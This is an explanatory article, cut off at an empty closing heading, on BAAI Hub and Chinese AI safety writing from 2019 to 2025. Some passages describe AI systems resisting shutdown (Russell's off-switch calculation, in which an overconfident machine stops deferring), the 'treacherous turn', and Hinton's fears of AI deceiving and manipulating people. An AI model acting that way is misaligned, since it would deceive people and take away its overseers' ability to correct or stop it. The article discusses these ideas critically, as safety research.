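# BAAI Hub (智源社区) as a Chinese venue for AI safety writing, 2019 to 2025

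## What is BAAI Hub, and who writes for it?

BAAI Hub (智源社区, "Zhiyuan Community") is the community platform of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan 智源 in Chinese), a state-backed non-profit laboratory. It consists of a website and a public account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app that organisations also use to send articles to subscribers. BAAI built some of China's first large language models, and its annual conference features Chinese AI researchers alongside some of the best-known foreign ones. This makes its platform an obvious place to look for what Chinese readers could learn about AI safety, and when.

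### The laboratory behind the platform

BAAI says it was founded in November 2018 and that its founding members were AI companies, universities and research institutes, which it does not name. Ding and Xiao (2023), in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, list its sponsors as the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Beijing city government and the city's Communist Party committee. They also list scholars from Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and business leaders from companies such as Baidu, Xiaomi and ByteDance.

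Ding and Xiao see this arrangement as a change in how the Chinese state funds AI research. The state had usually funded it through grants from the national science foundation. BAAI and two similar laboratories, in Hangzhou and Shenzhen, instead pool money, staff and computing power, and often fund or build models directly. Ding and Xiao also consider BAAI China's most ambitious initiative explicitly aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

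BAAI made its name with a family of models called WuDao (悟道). BAAI and Tsinghua released the first in December 2020. It had 2.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and took two weeks to train on 64 Nvidia chips. More than 100 scientists from several universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on the fuller WuDao 1.0, according to Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service. WuDao 2.0 followed in summer 2021 with an advertised 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained.

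Ding and Xiao think coverage overhyped WuDao 2.0. It was a bundle of separate models for language, images and combinations of the two, and one of them was a joint project of Alibaba and Tsinghua. No paper clearly describes a 1.75-trillion-parameter model, so outsiders could not easily assess it.

The laboratory had a worse embarrassment in April 2022, when readers found more than ten plagiarised sections in its 200-page survey of large models. The survey had nearly a hundred co-authors. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week for a whole section. Ding and Xiao see this as a sign that BAAI might struggle to coordinate large groups of contributors and control the quality of their work.

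BAAI also has influence through the people who have worked there. The South China Morning Post calls it the cradle of Chinese language-model research and notes that WuDao researchers have since taken leading roles elsewhere in the industry. One nickname for BAAI is the "Whampoa Academy of AI", after the 1920s military school whose graduates commanded armies on both sides of the Chinese civil war.

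BAAI's chairman is Huang Tiejun, a Peking University computer scientist and its former president, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* and other profiles. Wang Zhongyuan is now president. Zheng (2026), in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*, reported that BAAI launched four AI agents at the June 2026 conference, including one that reads heart scans. The laboratory remains active although the United States added it to the Entity List, an export-control list, in March 2025.

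Safety research is a small part of this work. The policy analyst Karson Elmgren, in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, writes that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research", despite how much Huang has said on the subject. Similarly, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study of which Chinese bodies could work with foreign governments' AI safety institutes, recommends BAAI as a partner for international cooperation, but recommends Shanghai AI Lab, another state-backed laboratory, for technical research and evaluations as well. Any influence BAAI has had on AI safety in China has probably come mostly from bringing people together and giving them an audience.

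The main means is the conference, which BAAI has held every year since 2019. The 2022 conference ran online for three days with more than 200 experts, including the cryptographer Adi Shamir and the neuroscientist Karl Friston, according to the Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022). The 2023 conference, on 9 and 10 June, had online and in-person sessions, according to Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023). It included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise for AI safety and governance, co-hosted the forum and describes it in *AI Safety in China #1*. A promotional release on Barchart (2026) claims more than 10,000 people on site and over 5 million online viewers for the 2026 conference, but these figures don't measure BAAI Hub's readership.

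### The website, the WeChat account and the record

The Hub's WeChat account delivers articles in the app to subscribers, who pass them on to friends and groups, while its website is open to anyone with a browser. Much of the Chinese debate about AI happens on WeChat. Ding and Xiao studied what people in China were saying about large models by reading WeChat public accounts, threads on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and the mainstream press.

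BAAI also publishes on WeChat under the institute's own name, 智源研究院, and readers can easily confuse that corporate channel with the community's. In January 2021, for example, the institute used WeChat to announce Wen Hui, one of the WuDao models. Articles like this are press releases from the laboratory, not evidence of the community platform's editorial choices.

It is harder to establish who writes for the Hub. BAAI's English introduction does not mention the platform, and neither does Concordia AI's newsletter on the 2023 conference. The opening date, editors, posting rules and number of users would have to come from the Hub's own pages. So would dated examples of the articles one would expect there, such as conference transcripts, interviews, paper digests, explainers and reposts from other accounts. Reports on the conference and on BAAI's leaders can show who spoke, when, and roughly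 what they said, but not whether a transcript then appeared on the Hub. The Hub may also have covered a subject even if no article on it is known.

It is easier to trace how one talk became a Chinese article through the commercial press. On 9 June 2023 the investors' app Longport carried an announcement, *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), that Huasheng News would stream the next day's talks on its own app, on the microblogging site Weibo and on its WeChat video account. The programme included a dialogue between Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi), a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. The financial news outlet Wallstreetcn published a written account on the day of the dialogue, which Longport also ran in English as Wallstreetcn's *"Turing Award winner" Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023).

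Such speed is normal. When figures such as Sam Altman, Yoshua Bengio or Russell give interviews, several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse them, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024) by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk. English-speaking readers seldom follow Chinese figures as closely. With several outlets covering famous foreign speakers, Chinese readers did not depend on BAAI Hub to learn what Altman or Russell thought. An organiser can ask a speaker to check the Chinese text before publication, whereas a newsroom publishing the same day has little time to do so. Unless an article states that the speaker approved it, the recording is the more reliable source for exact wording.

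Someone searching in English for "BAAI" or "Zhiyuan" could also miss the English versions of these two items, because both mistranslate the name of the 智源大会 (BAAI Conference). The name appears as "Beijing Zhijing Conference" in the Wallstreetcn piece. In the Longport announcement, it is "Beijing Intelligence Conference" in the headline and "Beijing Zhuyuan Conference" in the text.

Chinese web pages can also be hard to preserve. In *China x AI Reference List*, Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mark one Chinese article on testing large models as "failed to archive". They call machine translation useful but imperfect, and advise people who don't read Chinese to be cautious about forming strong views from a few selected sources.

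### Four terms

*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a Chinese-language survey from Peking University by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), defines alignment (对齐) as bringing an AI system's behaviour into line with human intentions and values. It divides alignment into four goals: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The definition is broad, so an article about 对齐 may deal with a chatbot's manners or with human survival. Ji and colleagues have both in mind, since they open with the 2023 statement by AI experts that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

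Superalignment (超级对齐) is the alignment of AI systems more capable than the people who supervise them. Ordinary alignment methods rely on human judgement, with people comparing a model's answers and training moving the model towards the ones they prefer. This stops working well once people can no longer tell which answer is better. The term has since entered official use in Beijing, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation leads a key laboratory of AI safety and superalignment together with two universities, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

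Interpretability (可解释性) is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Elmgren describes its "mechanistic" branch as building tools to understand AI systems and intervene in them through their internal mechanisms. The Chinese word also covers what English speakers call explainability, an older field that includes ways of justifying a single decision, such as a refused loan, without examining the model's internals. A Chinese headline about 可解释性 may therefore have little to do with advanced AI. Wagner and colleagues similarly note that a national funding programme for "explainable" AI includes some directions relevant to safety and others aimed at better performance in fields such as medicine.

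Anquan (安全) causes the most trouble in translation because it means both safety, which is protection against accidents and unintended harm, and security, which is protection against deliberate attack. Concordia AI translates the title of the 2023 forum, AI安全与对齐, as "AI Safety and Alignment", while the English version of Wallstreetcn's article uses "AI security and alignment".

The ambiguity extends to Chinese regulation, where an anquan assessment can be about leaked data or a hacked server. Concordia AI thought the assessments in a 2023 expert draft of an AI law were probably concerned mainly with cybersecurity, data security, privacy and discrimination, though the drafters also seemed somewhat worried about more dangerous capabilities. So a count of Chinese articles with anquan in the title would greatly overstate how many of them discuss losing control of AI.

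### Reading what Chinese experts say in public

Elmgren considers whether Chinese scientists who warn about AI on state-backed platforms mean what they say. In Elmgren's account, experts who know the system generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Communist Party guidelines, and prominent people occasionally repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a position, experts have considerable room to speak about their own field, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

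At a UN Security Council meeting in 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for AI to remain under human control, with people able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Zeng Yi, a scientist who advises the Chinese government, spoke separately at the same meeting and went further, warning that AI carries a risk of human extinction and that a solution might take decades to find. Concordia AI, which reported both speeches, treats the ambassador's as a sign of government awareness and Zeng's as evidence of worry among the Chinese elite. That distinction seems right, because an adviser's fears are not state policy, even if the state lets him express them at the UN.

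Elmgren also considers the more cynical view that talk of safety is a performance for foreigners, but finds it unlikely. Most of the statements he cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Whatever the speakers' motives, they mainly affected opinion inside China. This argument works well for articles written in Chinese for Chinese subscribers, which one would expect to find on BAAI Hub. It is weaker for the showpiece sessions of the BAAI Conference. Foreign guests took part in those, and Western media reported widely on Altman's 2023 speech, so a Chinese speaker there could expect foreigners to be listening.

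Vanity is a more plausible motive than deception. Elmgren suspects that some experts take up AI safety largely to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists, and thinks this is more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. Huang wrote about machines that surpass the human brain as early as 2015, but Elmgren finds no sign that Huang's calls for stronger defences have changed how BAAI allocates its resources. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, came to the subject later, but his laboratory supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

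A writer's financial interests can matter too. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned for years that neural networks are unreliable and hard to control. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems. His warnings may be sincere, and Elmgren treats them as sincere, but readers should know that he works for a company that could benefit from them.

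## What did it publish on AI safety before ChatGPT?

In the three and a half years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, BAAI issued a set of AI principles, Huang Tiejun co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AGI, and BAAI's chairman at the time publicly discussed a book on alignment with its author. No known source shows that any of this appeared on BAAI Hub.

### The Beijing AI Principles

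On 25 May 2019, six months after its founding, BAAI led the release of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), fifteen short rules for developing, using and governing AI. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later warned the UN Security Council about human extinction, led the drafting. The principles were backed by Peking University, Tsinghua University, two of the Academy's institutes and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019).

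Most of the fifteen principles are about matters such as privacy, fairness and jobs. Under "Control Risks", which is closer to AI safety, developers should keep making their systems more mature, robust, reliable and controllable. The English wording avoids the ambiguity of anquan, which can mean safety or security, by using "security" for data, "safety" for the system's surroundings, and both for the AI system itself. "Long-term Planning" encourages continuous research on the risks of AGI and of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Another principle favours international cooperation, partly to avoid a "malicious AI race".

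TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles a step in the right direction* (2019) compared the Beijing principles with those the OECD had just issued. It called the OECD's "bland" and credited the Beijing drafters for acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence at all. It also complained of a lack of concrete steps, which is fair, since the drafters didn't specify who should do or pay for the long-term research. BAAI also published the principles in English, and a German data-protection journal reprinted them that October as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019).

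BAAI's next steps were mostly in ethics and governance. By December 2020 Zeng was directing its Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety, and BAAI ran a session called "Security and Safety of Data and AI" at a Tsinghua University forum. BAAI's corporate website carried a separate set of principles on AI for children, which Zeng (2020) presented in a slide deck that November. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), co-written by BAAI's Huang, reviewed the guidelines that Chinese companies and institutions had published by then.

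### The 2021 paper on AGI

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) dealt with AGI directly. It appeared in a Chinese engineering journal, and a Chinese Academy of Engineering consulting project funded it. Replying to a question from jskatt in *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions*, a research analyst at Concordia AI credited the paper to Huang and Gao Wen, both members of a committee that advises the government on AI strategy. But they are the last two of its seven authors, positions that senior scientists often take on papers their juniors largely wrote.

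Liu and colleagues trace the danger to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** A system might diagnose patients accurately, but if doctors can't see which factors it weighed, they can trust it only as far as its statistics go. Nor can they confirm that nothing has interfered with its objective.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** The examples are familiar ones from ordinary computing, such as a European rocket that failed because a number had too many digits for its hardware.
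- **The "uncontrollability of consciousness".** People may control the first version of an AGI well. If it then redesigns itself, and each version is better at redesigning than the last, it will eventually be far beyond their understanding.

Karson Elmgren points out in Logogram that this roughly matches a scheme Western researchers had already used. Its parts are assurance (understanding and monitoring a system), robustness (coping with unexpected conditions) and specification (giving the system the right goal).

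The paper is strongest on testing. Liu and colleagues treat people and AGI as principal and agent, economists' terms for someone who delegates a task and someone who carries it out. An AGI could adapt its strategy to its circumstances, so people could not infer from its behavior early in development that it will be reliable later. They connect this with the "treacherous turn", in which an AI obeys people while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough not to need to.

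For the research stage, the paper recommends better theory, more work on interpretability, and common standards for model design, training and data. It also recommends limiting an AGI's actions with explicit rules, monitoring its behaviour, and interrupting it when it departs from the values people have set. Once AGI is in use, the paper recommends that people choose its motives and give it human values. It also calls for international cooperation and training more specialists, and acknowledges that Chinese universities and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe.

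Much of this comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, including the treacherous turn and four ways of choosing an AI's motives. Designers can write the rules or goals directly, limit the system's ambitions, start with a system whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or specify a process by which the AI works out the right norms for itself. Liu and colleagues also repeat a standard objection to writing goals directly: an AI told to make people smile might do it by stimulating their facial muscles.

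In Logogram, Elmgren finds parts of the paper confused, such as its recommendation to build AGI on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, partly because this would make models easier to interpret. He objects that researchers are very far from interpreting any significant mechanism in a deep learning system, and that a general learning mechanism could be harder to understand than several specialised ones. The meaning of "consciousness" also changes within the paper. In the passage on meta-learning it is something to develop, apparently a humanlike way of learning, while elsewhere it is what lets an AGI escape control.

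Elmgren's other example is the advice on values. Liu and colleagues call evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil values. These algorithms would generate rules at random, score them, and discard those with low scores. Liu and colleagues then say that imitating the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and require whole-brain emulation, a complete computer simulation of a brain. Elmgren says this reads like "a ramble of some related thoughts".

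He seems right, and the evolutionary proposal has a more serious problem than the sudden change of direction. The algorithm needs a function that scores candidate values, and anyone who could write that function correctly would already have solved most of the problem. The smiling example shows how easily such a function goes wrong. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the advice on meta-learning, which is that AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. The paper is more useful as a short Chinese introduction to Bostrom than as a research plan.

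### Russell's book and the 2021 dialogue

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book on how to keep control of advanced AI, offered Chinese readers a more carefully worked-out approach. It came out in English in October 2019. A Chinese translation followed between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, according to *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which describes his research centre's work. The Concordia analyst told jskatt that Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, then BAAI's chairman, both endorsed the translation.

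In 2021 Zhang also discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at a conference that the analyst calls one of China's most prestigious on AI. This was almost certainly the BAAI Conference, which Zhang's institute ran. The centre's list of Russell's talks for the period doesn't include the dialogue, and no transcript is known, so it is hard to say how much Zhang agreed with Russell.

Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. For example, he blames social media systems built to maximise "engagement" for driving users towards extremes. In an article for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he predicts that the standard model will become less and less tenable in practice because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly.

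He proposes that a machine's only aim should be to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine should start out uncertain which future that is and treat people's behaviour as evidence. His centre has shown formally that such a machine will let people switch it off.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the owner, who allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. So the robot does best to let the owner control the off switch. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

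The result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner decides wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting at once only if *e* is below 40%. If the robot is 95% sure the action is good, *e* must be below 5%. A machine that is very confident, rightly or wrongly, therefore has little reason to defer to people who sometimes make mistakes.

Russell says that such machines are provably beneficial only "under some conditions", and describes the work as still in its first phase. Among other complications, real machines will have to serve many people whose preferences conflict and deal with other machines that may not cooperate.

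Russell's approach is quite different from what Liu and colleagues recommend. They want to give the machine the right values and use rules to make it follow them, whereas Russell wants the machine always to be uncertain whether its values are right. Huang put his name to the paper and endorsed Russell's book in the same year. But endorsing a book doesn't mean accepting every argument in it, and Huang's endorsement doesn't show that BAAI adopted Russell's programme.

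### Concordia AI's lectures and translations

Concordia AI ran a lecture series that its analyst, in the reply to jskatt, called the first in China on AI alignment. The speakers included Paul Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI; the physicist Max Tegmark; Rohin Shah of DeepMind; the machine-learning researchers David Krueger and Jacob Steinhardt; and Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment. Concordia AI translated several alignment works into Chinese to publicise the series.

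The analyst doesn't date the lectures but says they had "recently wrapped up", in a reply that quotes a talk from February 2022. Others in the thread mention the Future Fund, a grant-maker that collapsed in November 2022, as if it were still active. The series therefore probably ended in 2022, before ChatGPT. The analyst doesn't name a host or publisher, and nothing else connects the lectures or the translations to BAAI Hub.

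Chinese readers had other sources on AI safety. Contributors to jskatt's thread listed Chinese versions of Shah's *Alignment Newsletter*, which summarised new research, and of Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. They knew of no Chinese equivalent of AGI Safety Fundamentals, an English-language introductory course, and one of them warned that translators would have to keep censors from blocking their work. The Concordia analyst thought that many Chinese safety researchers were working on robustness and interpretability rather than on how to give an AI the right goals.

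### Did the conferences ignore the subject before 2023?

In October 2023, Concordia AI reported that more Chinese academics had begun to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. But it found that before 2023 the topic was still too uncommon to merit dedicated discussion at China's two main AI conferences, BAAI's and the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai.

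What is known of BAAI's early conferences mostly fits this. The first opened on 31 October 2019, and its organisers presented it as an event for insiders that would return to the technology itself, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕* (2019). A vice-minister of science did mention the national principles for governing AI at the opening. About 150,000 people watched the 2020 conference online, according to the Foreign Affairs Office of Beijing Municipal Government's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020). One of its 19 specialised forums was on AI ethics and governance, according to Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference*. But an ethics forum can easily spend its time on privacy and bias without getting to AGI.

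The 2021 dialogue is harder to reconcile with the finding. If BAAI's chairman and Stuart Russell discussed AGI safety on stage at the conference, as Concordia AI's own analyst reported, that was a dedicated discussion in the ordinary sense. The finding is more plausible if it means that neither conference had a separate forum on the subject. Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news outlet, makes this narrower claim, reporting that the 2023 BAAI Conference was the first with a full day of speeches on the risks of AGI. But its article draws on research by Concordia AI, which co-hosted the 2023 forum, so it is not independent confirmation.

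Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said in Carnegie Council's podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that discussion of frontier AI safety "really took off" in 2023, after ChatGPT. Chinese scientists had talked about losing control of AI before that, but sometimes meant a more immediate danger. At a 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University said that people had expected to lose control of robots only once they were about as intelligent as humans, but had lost it while machine intelligence was still rudimentary. Logogram reports that the present danger he had in mind was deepfake fraud.

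## What did the 2023 alignment forum bring to Chinese readers?

On 10 June 2023, speakers at the BAAI Conference spent a full day discussing why people might lose control of advanced AI and what researchers could do about it. Sam Altman of OpenAI opened the forum, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, closed it. The subject was already in the Chinese news, partly because of an open letter published that spring. No BAAI Hub article on the letter or the forum has been found, nor has a Chinese transcript of any of the talks, so this section relies on press reports and Concordia AI's own account.

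### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. If the laboratories didn't stop quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It sought to halt only the race towards ever larger, unpredictable models, not AI research in general.

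The institute offers translations into French, Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese but not Chinese, so many Chinese readers probably learned of the letter through the press. *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity* (Gong, 2023) set out the letter's demands in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, though in English.

Huang Tiejun signed the letter, according to Logogram. So did Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles. Zeng explained his reasons to Shen (2023), a reporter for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. He said large models were developing so fast that a potential risk could become real within weeks, while companies rushed to build them and few people discussed how to prevent harm. He thought six months was too short to think through the risks and guard against them, but much better than no preparation. He considered AI as important a threat as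 climate change, and possibly more urgent.

Huang's signature required little sacrifice from BAAI, because the pause would not have delayed the language models he presented at the June conference. They had 7 billion and 33 billion parameters and were far behind GPT-4.

Zeng also helped to survey Chinese opinion. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, where he works, collected anonymous online answers from 566 people by 4 April for *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023). About 27% supported the pause and another 6% wanted to pause research on all large models, while 31% opposed a pause and 30% thought it would have no effect. But 91% wanted a compulsory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in services to society. The respondents were not typical of the public, since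 92% already knew about large models. Zeng had signed the pause letter, so he was not a neutral investigator.

The write-up also gives conflicting descriptions of the 45.71% figure. In one place it is the share of the pause's opponents who work on large models, and in another it is the share of people working on large models who opposed the pause. The second must be right, because 32 out of 70 is 45.71%, while no whole number out of the survey's 173 opponents gives that percentage. So nearly half of the respondents who work on large models opposed a pause, although 81% of that group supported the compulsory framework.

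On 26 May Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, called for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI, in a speech mostly about the benefits of large models. Concordia AI knew of no head of a major Chinese technology company who had publicly mentioned loss of control before him.

### The programme

Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated the forum. According to the advance programme that Longport carried, the day ran from 9 a.m., when Altman appeared by video, to Hinton's closing speech at 4:40 p.m. Other listed speakers included Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, and BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, who had discussed Russell's book with him in 2021. Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder known for his interpretability work, and Concordia AI's founder, Xie Minxi (Brian Tse), were also there. Concordia AI reports that people from DeepMind and Peking University spoke too,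 but doesn't name them.

The technical sessions covered AI reliability, safety research on Chinese language models, the alignment of large models, and how to ensure these models pursue the "correct" goals. No detailed account of these sessions has turned up, so it is hard to tell how much of the work was new.

A Chinese book whose title Longport translates as "Man-Machine Alignment" was also launched at the forum. It was almost certainly a translation of *The Alignment Problem* by Brian Christian, who also spoke that day. The Chinese title makes it clearer than the English one that the alignment is between people and machines. The book may have been more useful to ordinary readers than the speeches, because it gave them a full-length popular introduction in Chinese.

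The conference as a whole had official support. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023) reports that a vice-minister of science and technology and a deputy mayor of Beijing spoke at the opening ceremony, and it describes AI risks and ethics as a particular focus of the event. Their presence suggests that officials did not find the subject embarrassing, though it doesn't show that the government agreed with the safety speakers.

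Some of the foreign guests spoke elsewhere in Beijing that week. The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger discussed AI's risks at Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) on 8 June, according to AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). Russell met experts and students at another Tsinghua institute, I-AIIG, the next day, according to its *Leading AI Expert Stuart Russell Visits I-AIIG* (2023).

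### Altman's appeal to China

Altman predicted that AI systems might surpass human experts in nearly every field within ten years and eventually produce more than some of the largest companies, according to Global Times' *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023). He expected this to raise living standards for everyone, provided that countries managed the risks together. He said most attention was going to the problems of existing AI, which he was confident people would solve, and he wanted more cooperation on future systems.

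According to Synced, Altman proposed that countries agree on international norms and standards through a process that includes all of them, and that they build trust by developing powerful systems safely in a way others can verify. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, as a precedent. The comparison is weak in one respect, because inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, but nobody in 2023 had an agreed way to measure whether a model was safe. Altman acknowledged that the plan would be difficult and suggested starting with scientists, who could share advances in safety while respecting intellectual property.

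He also asked for Chinese contributions to alignment research and suggested scalable oversight as one direction. In scalable oversight, AI systems help people supervise other AI systems. This responds to the problem behind superalignment, but someone still has to check the AI systems that assist with the supervision.

Some Chinese researchers had already started working on alignment. From May 2023, a Peking University laboratory released free tools for safer training, including Beaver. Training on human feedback usually gives each answer a single score, so a very helpful answer can score well despite being somewhat harmful. Beaver's method makes the model as helpful as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm below a limit. The resulting model did better on safety measures than Alpaca, which was built on the same base model. Concordia AI welcomed the work but was unsure how promising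 the approach was.

An appeal from OpenAI could do little about the shortage of funding for safety research. Fu Jie, who studies interpretability in Hong Kong, estimated in Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he couldn't get enough money for it.

Altman added that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models. He presented this as part of the company's safety efforts but gave no date and named no model, according to The Star's *OpenAI's CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). BAAI had just done the same on a larger scale when Huang opened the conference by releasing WuDao 3.0, a set of open models, and a testing platform called FlagEval. China Policy pointed out that the training data for the language models remained closed. FlagEval rated models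 on accuracy, efficiency and robustness, using more than 84,000 questions. Those ratings help someone choose a model, but they wouldn't show whether it was likely to deceive people or resist correction.

### Russell and Yao on whose interests AI serves

In the dialogue with Yao, Russell argued that nobody understands large language models well enough to vouch for them. Aircraft engineers can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but language model developers can't connect a model's design to its behaviour because they don't know what happens inside it. Russell also said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 do not understand the world or really answer questions, and that language models are only part of what AGI requires.

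Russell was most worried about competition between technology companies, which had said they would keep developing stronger systems regardless of the risks. He warned that people could lose control of their future to such systems, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to people.

Yao was more concerned about the people who own the machines. According to Wallstreetcn, Yao argued that an owner may want to change how others behave and hide that intention inside a complex program, so nobody should assume a machine is fair. Yao concluded that people need to solve their own problems before they consider how to control AI.

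Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people want and help them get it faces a serious difficulty when people's interests conflict. Suppose an action is worth +10 to a machine's owner and −3 to each of five other people. A machine that gives everyone equal weight will not take the action, because the total is 10 − 15 = −5, so the owner has a reason to buy one that serves only the owner and will take it. Better methods for learning people's preferences would not remove that incentive.

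Yao's remedy was for countries to agree on how to govern AI before anyone built AGI and before an arms race began. To pursue this, he and Russell joined the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and AIR's dean, Zhang Yaqin, in bringing more than 20 scientists and governance experts to Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. Some of them signed a call for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance, according to Tsinghua AIR. The signatories included Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, whom the institute lists as an adviser to BAAI, but none of them could commit a government or a company to anything.

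### Hinton, Huang and the problem of control

Hinton's talk, "Two Paths to Intelligence", was partly about hardware. Ordinary computers store what a neural network has learned as numbers, which can outlast any particular machine. Hinton had been studying an alternative he called mortal computation, in which a network uses the physical quirks of one device. This would need much less energy, but the network's knowledge would be lost when the device failed. He had also devised a training method suited to such devices, and it worked on standard sets of small images.

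Synced's summary leaves out how this led him to expect superintelligence sooner than he used to. The missing step is probably an argument he made elsewhere that year. Brains are mortal in his sense, so people can pass on what they know only slowly, through language. Digital networks use more energy than brains, but their weights can be copied exactly, so thousands of copies can each learn something different and then pool what they learned.

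On control, Hinton argued that people would want to use superintelligent systems to manipulate voters and win wars. He also expected the systems to become extremely good at deceiving people, and so able to get them to do almost anything. To invade a building in Washington, for example, a system would only have to convince a crowd that doing so would save democracy. Hinton said he couldn't see how to prevent this, and knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something far more intelligent. He saw one small advantage for people, which is that AI did not evolve and so may lack humans' competitive and aggressive goals.

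Huang agreed that people would struggle to control an entity more intelligent than themselves, according to Concordia AI's short summary, and argued that they know too little about building safe AI to close the discussion. In 2023, according to Logogram, he also pointed out that AI already had access to sensors more precise than human sense organs, and that language models had more general knowledge than any individual. These examples only weakly support his case. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, yet people still control them. The danger Hinton described depends on a system's goals and its ability to deceive, which may not follow from sharper sensors or more knowledge.

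Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the opposite view at the conference on 9 June. He said that AI was nowhere near human-level intelligence, noting that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while machines needed extensive engineering, maps and sensors. He expected future systems to plan towards goals and thought that people could control them by designing the right cost function, a formula that scores possible outcomes. In his view, such systems would not aim to dominate the world, because nobody would have given them that goal.

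LeCun's solution is close to what Russell calls the standard model of AI, and it faces the same objection, that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want. A system might also seek power without being told to, because power is useful for most goals. LeCun may have been right that human-level AI was further off than Hinton feared, but that would only give people more time to find the right formula.

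Tegmark, who also spoke on 9 June, put his hopes in mechanistic interpretability. Neuroscientists can record only a limited number of neurons at once and face ethical limits on experiments, while AI researchers can inspect and alter every part of an artificial network. Tegmark thought this made artificial networks much easier to understand than brains, and that researchers might one day build a system guaranteed to be trustworthy. However, researchers can see every number in a network and still not know what billions of them do together.

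### What the press passed on

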